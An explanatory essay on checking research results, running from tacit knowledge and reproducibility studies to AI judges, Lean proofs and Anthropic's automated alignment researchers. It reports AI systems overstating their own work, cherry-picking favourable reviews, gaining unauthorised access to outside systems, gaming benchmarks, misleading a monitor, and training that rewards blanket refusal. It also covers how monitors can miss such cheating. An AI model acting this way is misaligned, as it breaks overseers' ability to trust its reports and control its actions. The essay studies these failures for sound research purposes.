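The report still gives 100 deceptive answers before fine-tuning and 50 after. With the correct labels, the original model misled users on 40 prompts (8%) and the fine-tuned model on 110 (22%). A rerun with new seeds would repeat the mistake, and so would a reimplementation that kept the test software and the grader. Reading the answers might not help either, unless the checker knew that the software had run the code.

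### Tacit knowledge and the laser builders

In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of *tacit knowledge*, which is what people know how to do but can't fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Much project context is easier to put into words. The engineer could have described the faulty prompts in one sentence, but no one had written that description down.

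In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge passes between scientists by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

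Nobody Harry Collins interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Laboratories learned how to build one by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had succeeded, or by hiring someone who had worked there. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

Collins describes one of the missing details in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, and people working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (resistance to changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

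Laboratories that had built a working laser often didn't know which details mattered. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory couldn't machine them that precisely. But another laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A checker who talks to the original team may also pick up its mistaken beliefs about what matters.

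Western laboratories took about two decades to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. They succeeded only after researchers from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other. The Russian techniques included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could make such results easier to repeat.

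### When a replication fails

Everyone could see whether a laser worked, so a laboratory whose laser failed knew the fault was its own. Many experiments have no such test. If a second team doesn't get the reported result, the claim may be false or the team may lack the skill. One could judge the team's skill by whether it gets the right result, but the two sides disagree about what the right result is. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

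Harry Collins's best-known example is the search for gravitational waves around 1970. Joseph Weber reported detecting them, and other groups found nothing. To judge whether their detectors were good enough, scientists had to know whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and only a good detector could show that.

The same doubt applies to reimplementations of machine-learning experiments. In the earlier calculation, the original was still right in about 43% of mismatches. If the checker got 95% of reimplementations right instead of 68%, that figure would be about 10%. How strongly a mismatch counts against the original therefore depends heavily on the checker's reliability, which can't be determined from the disputed result.

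A checker can partly test their own competence by first reproducing a result that nobody disputes, as a positive control. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the part they rebuilt against a number in the paper before starting compute-heavy runs. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it this way.

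The control is less useful if the undisputed task is easier than the disputed one. This matters for claims that depend on elicitation. Suppose a team reports that a model lies under pressure, and a checker can't get it to lie. The team can always reply that the checker applied the wrong pressure. Unlike the laser builders, who couldn't send their skills in a file, a machine learning team can settle the matter by sending the prompts that worked, which the checker can run in minutes.

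### What machine-learning papers leave out

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted an attempt as successful if it confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims, with some allowance for small differences, and succeeded with 162 papers (64%). For 50 papers, Raff also emailed the authors, often to ask about unclear or missing details.

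| Contact with the authors | Papers | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| No author replied | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

Replies were not randomly assigned, so the gap between 85% and 4% overstates what a reply achieves. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have been motivating. Authors with unsound results might avoid answering, but Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. Many replies probably supplied something the paper lacked.

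Raff also recorded how many readings each paper took before the implementation seemed complete. Only 45 papers needed a single reading, and Raff reproduced all of them. Another 75 needed six or more. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, with interruptions. Raff did all this work alone, on papers published up to 2017 and mostly chosen out of personal interest, so another reader might have struggled with different papers.

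The benchmark PaperBench includes experts' detailed lists of what someone must do to reproduce a set of machine-learning papers. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,921 of these requirements with the papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them, and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing settings made up about a quarter of the gaps in the papers.

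Released code can fill some of these gaps, but it may also contradict the paper. For seven of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used, the released model's description or configuration file gave a different setting from the text. A checker then has to find out which setting produced the reported number. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, and the best rate for papers without code was 15%. The two groups contained different papers, and no person attempted them, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from missing information.

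Ambiguity can also make a sound result look wrong. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* with AI agents. Eleven of the papers left at least one choice unspecified, which prevented a unique reproduction. For one paper, the researchers ran the analysis in 12 workable ways and got distances between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one way gave the published value of about 2.70. A checker who tried a single way would probably have reported a mismatch, though the researchers don't conclude that the published findings are unreliable.

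Some of the missing knowledge is available elsewhere. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproduction system built around three types of tacit knowledge that Collins distinguished. *Relational* knowledge is the details that authors omit because they expect readers to know related work, and the system looks for it in the code of cited papers. *Somatic* knowledge comes from practical experience, which the system imitates by running its code and correcting it. *Collective* knowledge is a field's shared habits, which the system infers from many implementations. On 40 papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10% on average.

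Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit knowledge only if someone can work it out from related papers, their code and trial runs. The 60 faulty labels fall outside that definition because no other paper mentions them and running the experiment produces no error.

### Every checker starts again

Ma explains why recovering context takes so much work. An author has something like a network in mind, in which evidence supports claims and claims depend on assumptions. Writing turns this network into a sequence of paragraphs and drops many of the connections, partly because listing every assumption would be tedious. Anyone who checks the paper, human or AI, has to rebuild the network, and one checker's work doesn't help the next unless somebody publishes it. If an AI system wrote the paper from a short instruction, there may never have been a network to recover.

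Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as what he calls a *blueprint*. It lists claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and records which ones support or contradict which others. A reader can then inspect one connection at a time. Building a blueprint takes expert judgement, and Ma offers a prototype but does not measure how much checking time it saves.

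Whether writing the context down saves time depends on how many people check the work. Suppose six of the ten hours in the invented check go on recovering context. If the team instead spends eight hours writing that context down, and each checker spends one hour reading it, the total for one checker rises from six hours to nine. For two checkers it falls from 12 hours to 10, and for five it falls from 30 to 13. Most reports probably attract few careful checkers, so the practice makes most sense for results that many people will build on. Making notes during the project would take less time. The engineer could have recorded the faulty prompts in a minute on the day they came up.

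### Asking the original team

The people who did the work already know its context. A member of the deception team could do the same check in four hours instead of ten, but probably shares the team's mistaken beliefs, such as its trust in the grader. Suppose such beliefs cause half of the wrong results, and the team member catches none of these and 80% of the others, or 40% overall. Suppose also that the outsider still catches 60%, that 70% of results are right, and that a redo takes 40 hours.

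| Checker | Hours per result, including redos | Wrong among accepted results | Cost of an accepted error at which this check is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team member, 4 hours | 8.8 | 20.5% | 73 to 140 hours |
| Outsider, 10 hours | 17.2 | 14.6% | 140 to 190 hours |

The original team is the better checker when an error would waste fairly little time, and an outsider is better when it would waste more. If an error would waste more than 190 hours, redoing everything is best, but only if somebody else does it, because the original team would repeat any mistake that comes from a belief its members share.

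The team also has a stake in the result. People usually look for a bug when they get a disappointing number, but have less reason to when they get the number they hoped for. The authors who graded agents' papers in the shadow evaluation were a useful exception, because they knew the subject but had not produced the work they were judging.

An outsider can get some of the team's knowledge by asking. Suppose an hour of questions, which also takes an hour of a team member's time, replaces the six hours of recovering context. The check then takes six hours of people's time, and the average falls from 17.2 to 13.2 hours per result. This assumes the answers are complete. One scientist told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor could miss an important detail by not knowing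 to ask about it. Broad questions help because a checker who asks "Which prompts or labels do you know to be wrong?" doesn't need to suspect the test software.

### Do agents' logs help?

When an agent has done the work, a checker may have nobody to ask, because the person who started the agent may not know why it dropped a variant. But the agent's instructions, commands and results are usually saved as text, which gives the checker a fuller record than most human projects leave.

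Liu and colleagues want to turn such records into organised research packages. After each working session, their software collects the decisions, experiments and dead ends, and marks whether each came from the person or the AI. In tests, AI agents given a package like this answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents given the paper and its code. Success at reproducing results rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. The tests don't show how much time a human checker would save.

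Reading a raw log can take nearly as long as redoing the experiment. At 250 words a minute, a 500,000-word log takes about 33 hours to read, compared with 40 hours for the redo. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that long agent logs may be illegible to human experts, and that relying on them could hinder oversight.

An agent's own summary is shorter but less reliable. One agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested claimed to have reproduced 43 papers, but an AI auditor that examined its logs and output files confirmed only 10.

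A checker doesn't always need to read everything. A list of training jobs shows within seconds that a team ran nine fine-tuning methods and reported one. Finding faulty labels is harder, because the relevant log line may be one of thousands and may contain no word a checker would search for. Logs also rarely show what would have surprised the researchers, unless someone wrote down a prediction before the run.

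Reading the logs can also make a checker less independent. Liu and colleagues found that giving agents records of earlier failures on open-ended research tasks sped up progress but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier attempts. A human checker who follows an agent's reasoning from the beginning may similarly accept its choice of grader without noticing. One precaution is to list the likely faults before opening the log.

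## Can AI systems do the checking?

A language model can process in minutes a log that would take a person days to read. AI agents can also rerun code, rewrite it and repeat segments of training while the researcher does something else. In the invented case, a check took ten researcher hours, and checking plus redoing averaged 17.2 hours per result. If an AI system did the check and a researcher spent half an hour setting it up and reading its report, the average would fall to 7.7 hours. This assumes the system also caught 60% of the wrong results and raised no false alarms.

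If the system caught only 10% of the wrong results, the average time would be even lower, at 1.7 hours, but 28% of the accepted results would be wrong, compared with 30% with no checking. Its reports could be worded as confidently as the better system's, so a team that delegates its checking still has to spend human hours finding out how often the AI checker is right.

### How an AI judge grades a replication

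*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reimplement 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, which is not clearly less than the work of making one. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41% after 48 hours. Because grading took so long, Starace and colleagues built an AI judge.

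The judge works from a tree of requirements that one of each paper's authors helped to write. The top of the tree requires that the attempt reproduce the paper's main contributions. Each branch divides this into narrower requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or about 416 per paper. Before any grading, the benchmark runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that the results come from the code and not from the agent's notes. In the deception study, the three types of requirement might look like this:

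| Type | Example | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code fine-tunes the model on honest conversations | Documentation, source code, run script |
| Execution | The program scored all 500 prompts before and after fine-tuning | The same files and the log of the run |
| Result match | The deception rate falls from about 20% to about 10% | Documentation, run script, log and output files, but no source code |

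The judge is a language model that grades one requirement at a time, using the paper, the whole tree and the agent's files. When the files are too long for the model to read at once, it first ranks them by relevance and keeps the top ten. It then marks the requirement as pass or fail. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, an attempt might pass three of four equally weighted code requirements and both execution requirements but fail the only result requirement. If the result branch counts twice as much as each of the other two, the score is (75 + 100 + 2 × 0)/4, or about 44%, although the attempt did not reproduce the finding.

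To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge agreed with 83% of the human verdicts and cost about $66 per attempt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes it gave, was also 0.83. With the larger o1, the judge's F1 score was 0.84 and the cost was $830 per attempt. Random guessing scored 0.49.

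A judge that is 83% accurate on each requirement can still get the total score badly wrong. If it is equally likely to err on passes and on fails, an attempt that meets 20% of equally weighted requirements will score about 30%. The problem is worse when the verdict depends on every requirement. With ten essential requirements and independent errors, the judge would pass a perfect attempt on all ten only about 16% of the time.

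These models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably judge better. But people would still have to write the trees, which took weeks each. That work makes sense if many agents attempt the same paper, but for a single 40-hour experiment it would take longer than the redo. The tree also includes the expected result, which isn't known in advance for a new experiment.

Starace and colleagues also offer a version in which the judge grades only the code, without anyone running it. This reduces the grading cost to about $10. But o1's scores on this version and the full one had a correlation of only 0.48, so reading the code was a poor substitute for running it, even though the judge had a detailed list of what to look for.

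### Fifteen rounds without an acceptance

An AI system can also review a paper without a list, as a conference referee would. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a helper that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The evaluations ended in two rejections by the human authors.

In fifteen rounds, the helper's reviews never recommended acceptance, and they named many of the same faults as the human experts. In the personas paper, the human reviewer thought the main personality traits looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer called them "the friendliest possible case". Both reviewers also suspected that one of the measures was circular. The AI reviews were less useful for deciding which faults mattered most, because they listed the most damaging faults among many small ones, and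 the agents treated them all as about equally serious.

One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other tools were much more critical. An agent that can choose among reviewers can report the most favorable review, just as a team can try nine methods and report the best result.

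The reviews did lead to some useful work. After the first review of the personas paper gave it 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments. One of them, a comparison with a rival method, overturned the paper's main claim. In the other project, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the findings until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agent needed the data for that check, and the helper reading the finished paper never saw the data.

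These two projects don't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. Such a reviewer has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. In the invented case, the researcher would spend ten hours on each check and then redo every experiment, for 50 hours per result instead of 40. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewers judged the papers well or would reject anything. One way to find out would be to give the same reviewers the human authors' papers on the same questions, without saying who wrote them.

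### Agreement on soundness but not on the verdict

The automated review in the MLReplicate benchmark accepted 10 of the 37 AI-written papers it considered. Gaddipati and colleagues then asked three human experts to review each of those ten, and told them that AI systems had written the papers.

| What reviewers rated | Correlation between automated and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.29 |
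| Clarity or presentation | 0.39 |
| Quality or soundness | 0.77 |
| Significance or contribution | 0.84 |

The automated reviewers seem to rank papers by soundness much as people do (a correlation of 0.77), but their overall ratings are poor predictors of what people will conclude (0.29). With only ten papers, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.3 to 0.9 for soundness and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for overall ratings, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

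A high correlation also doesn't mean the scores agree. If an AI reviewer gave every paper two points more than a person did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the AI reviewer would accept papers that the person rejects. Something like this happened in MLReplicate, where the average human rating for every system was between borderline reject and reject, and all three experts gave one of the accepted papers a strong reject.

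No person reviewed the 27 papers that the automated review rejected, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. Leaving out those papers may also have lowered the correlations, because the ten accepted papers probably differ less than all 37 do. Asking people to review a random sample from both groups would have given more information for the same effort.

### When the checker makes the author's mistakes

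Cheap AI labour makes it possible to use many checkers, which helps a lot if they make different mistakes. If each checker catches 60% of wrong results and their misses are independent, two will together catch 84% and three about 94%. But suppose the checkers are copies of one model, and a third of the wrong results contain a fault that every copy overlooks, such as a grader that passes hedged lies. If each copy catches 90% of the other wrong results, it still catches 60% overall, but no number of copies can together catch more than 67%.

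| Number of AI checkers | Catch rate if misses are independent | Catch rate with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

In the invented case, 30 of every 100 results are wrong. Ten checkers with this blind spot would pass 10 of those, so 12.5% of the 80 accepted results would be wrong, even if all ten checkers agreed.

The risk is greatest when the same model writes and checks the experiment, since whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to approve it. In Otterson's pilot experiment, a critic from another company did better, which gives some support for using a different model. But different companies' models may still miss the same mistakes. Eigner and colleagues note that even independently developed programs tend to fail in the same cases.

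A team can measure part of this by planting faults in sound experiments and counting how many the AI checker finds. If it finds 24 of 30, its catch rate for such faults is probably between about 63% and 90%. The team should also include experiments without planted faults, to count false alarms. As with any positive control, the results may not apply to real faults. The bug detector torchtest2, for example, did much better on planted bugs than it could have done on real ones.

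How much a person has to trust the checker also depends on what it reports. If it points to a line of code that scores blank answers as honest, the researcher can confirm the error in a minute, whichever model found it. If it reports no errors, the researcher should be only as confident in that result as the checker's catch rate justifies.

### What a formal proof certifies

Ding and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence that can support an AI system's claims. They put formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical measurements, with a model's opinion in the bottom group. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms. A person doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so AI checking ought to work best on formal proofs.

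OpenAI provided a large test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express, the model had received about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript took three days to review, as Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for their agents' papers, one person would need 2,166 working days, or more than eight years.

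About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them less than a day after publication. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

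People still have to check the rest of the unverified work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

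When an AI system produces a Lean proof, the check can be fast. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it. By contrast, Wang spent over a month checking the AdaBoost proof, which AI models had taken two weeks to produce.

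Someone still has to compare the Lean code with the mathematics on the page. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of what can go wrong. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this and asked it to turn the argument into a Lean proof. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the written one is still wrong.

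One of the mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work is the extra derivative that Eigner and colleagues describe, which makes the Lean version of a lemma weaker than the written one. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. A reader can therefore rely on the Lean proof for the truth of the theorem, if its formal statement is the right one, but has to check the lemma separately before using it in other work.

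An AI system can help with this comparison too. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected that lemma, it found the mismatch in under four minutes. AI checkers are less reliable when nobody tells them where to look. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the meaning was preserved. Many of the formal statements were wrong.

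Some of these errors are hard to see because the code runs normally. If a translation replaces "odd" with "prime", Lean can still accept a proof of the new statement. Lean also gives the greatest lower bound of an empty set as 0, so a quantity that doesn't exist can look like an ordinary number. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem. As with the halting problem, a method that usually works may still be possible.

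### Confirming that the check addressed the claim

The gap between a claim and what a tool checks is wider for experiments than for mathematics. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim, what the tool runs, and the tool's verdict. In the deception study, the claim is that fine-tuning halves deception, the tool runs a script that counts a grader's labels, and the verdict is 10%. An AI agent can rerun the script a hundred times or rewrite it in another language. This would give strong evidence of what the script returns, but none about whether the grader recognises deception. Mathematicians can write their claims in Lean, but nobody has a formal definition of a misleading answer.

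Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure in which AI does most of the work and people have a limited amount to read. The researcher fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an agent can't replace a hard claim with an easier one. Each tool starts from the original wording rather than another tool's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread. The AI system then describes in plain language what each script literally does. For the faulty script, it might write "counts the answers that the grader labels deceptive, and treats blank answers as honest". A researcher could spot the problem in seconds without reading any code.

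The AI system can also change one thing that should affect the result and run the check again. If it replaces 50 honest answers with obvious lies and the measured rate doesn't move, the script isn't using the answers as the claim requires. Eigner and colleagues have described only one small run of their procedure, on two mathematical claims, so we don't know how often it catches errors or how much time it saves on experiments.

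Under this procedure, the researcher decides how to read ambiguous wording. If a paper gives the largest value of a function as 0.37 and the true maximum is 0.3679, the statement is correct unless the figure is meant to be exact. Similarly, an AI checker could find all 60 prompts on which the fine-tuned model falsely denied having tested the code, but someone on the deception team would have to decide whether a false denial counts as deception.

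## Which safety experiments are cheap to check?

Suppose someone claims to have found a prompt that makes a particular model lie about having tested some code. Finding the prompt may have taken weeks, but checking the claim takes a minute, because the checker only has to send the prompt and read the answer. Four things make the check this cheap:

- The claim is that something exists. One lie confirms it.
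- The checker can replay the evidence. This takes the prompt and access to the model, or at least a full record of what happened.
- The researcher fixed the measure before seeing any results. Someone who chooses a grader afterwards can choose the one that gives the best number.
- The test takes far less work than the search. A checker tries the one prompt that worked and skips the thousands that didn't.

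### Reported failures

In 2025, Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) through OpenAI's developer API. Anyone with an account could send the same prompts to the same models for as long as OpenAI offers them. This would not reproduce the tests exactly, because OpenAI had relaxed some of its safety filters for Anthropic. Anthropic also warned that many of the findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and filters.

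The number of replays a checker needs depends on how often the failure happens. If a model misbehaves in 15% of runs, 19 replays have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. At 1%, it takes 299. Researchers should therefore report how many attempts they made, or a checker who sees no failure in 20 replays won't know what to conclude.

Sometimes a transcript alone is enough to check a finding. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A transcript of such an incident shows which commands the model ran, and the affected organisation can compare them with its own records.

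Establishing that there were no other incidents takes much more work. Anthropic found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January.

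### Faulty benchmarks and formal proofs

A bug report about a benchmark, like a reported failure, is quick to check because the checker knows where to look. For example, Nadgir and colleagues report that an existing file gives away the answer to a CORE-Bench task, and a checker can open that file to see whether it does. At five minutes each, checking their 35 reports of errors and shortcuts would take about three hours, whereas the people who found the faults had to search for them.

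Confirming a fault doesn't show how much it changed the scores. Regrading saved attempts can, as it did in the computer-aided design study.

A machine-checked proof, such as the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, also takes little work to check, because anyone with the file can run the proof checker and compare the formal statement with the claim. But few claims about AI safety have a formal statement, so this rarely helps with safety experiments.

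### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Training methods are harder to check, because a better score can come from luck, leaked test questions or a model that has learned to refuse everything. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe an experiment designed to rule out most of these explanations. They built *automated alignment researchers*, agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model, and had them work on ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measured.

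For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Four other agents had first surveyed the published methods. Each researcher agent then repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped:

1. The agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it, before there were any results.
2. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
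3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents knew which benchmarks the program used but never saw the test questions. Their score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

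If an honesty score rises from 40% to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero overall.

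An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
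| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
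| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues then ran tests that the agents had not been optimising for. On a *held-out* benchmark, which the agents never knew about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, a tool in which one AI model creates situations meant to make another misbehave, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

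### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues turned each idea into a training run, repeated it with three seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

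The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, according to Anthropic's summary, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, but the agents could try again about 150 times. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost general ability. A researcher who saw that result would probably have adjusted the method and tried again.

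The agents' number is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high. Suppose 150 equally good methods each raise a model from 50% to 60% on four benchmarks of 200 questions, so each closes 20% of the gap. If the errors are independent, luck alone would make the best method seem to close nearly 30%. Noise that large can't explain the 82% on deception, but it could explain a noticeable part of the 26% on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time and resources.

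They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. That seems a fair reading. The experiment shows that a long automated search beats a single human attempt, but it didn't test how well the researchers would have done with the same 150 attempts.

### Why the benchmarks made checking cheap

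The experiment meets all four conditions. Its central claim is that a method exists which raises certain scores. The code and benchmarks are public, and the same program scored the models in every attempt. The search also took much longer than the test. The agents tried 163 methods against deception, which amounts to about 82 hours of training on one GPU. A checker can retrain the winning method in half an hour and score it in about as long, so the check's computing time is just over 1% of the search's training time.

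Chen and colleagues did the human part of the check earlier, before accepting each benchmark. They read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answer key was right and that the questions brought out the intended behaviour. If this took ten hours for one failure's benchmarks, it came to less than four minutes for each of the 163 methods. The invented deception team has to do the same work for a single result. The sample is also small enough that, even if all 25 answers in the key are right, up to 11% of the whole key could still be wrong.

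A score also doesn't show how the agent got it, so somebody has to look for cheating. After each run, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

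The monitor may have missed other attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not do so. A person who doubts the monitor can read the code of the winning method, which is much less work than reading 1,601 records.

### What the scores leave open

Even without cheating, a score can reflect the test more than the behaviour. Chen and colleagues showed this by letting agents optimise for a single benchmark. On prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks that measure the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A checker who reran only the first benchmark would have confirmed the 70.9% without finding out that the improvement didn't carry over.

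In a repeat of the test on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. Each team's best method did well on that team's benchmark, but the average change on the unseen tests was close to zero. Refusing more was often the easiest way to score well. On one benchmark, the methods that a separate check rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. Optimising for several different benchmarks, as in the main experiment, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

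The ranking of the best methods may not mean much either. Chen and colleagues used Petri, which scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, to test four methods from different places on the deception leaderboard.

| Model | Petri score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 |
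| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 |

The margins of error on the last two scores are about 0.6, so the winner was no better than the middling method in this test. The worst method left the model less safe than before. Chen and colleagues tested only eight methods in this way, four of them on prompt injection, and don't claim that progress really stops at the middle of the leaderboard. Still, a checker should be more willing to believe that the training helped than that the winning method is the best one.

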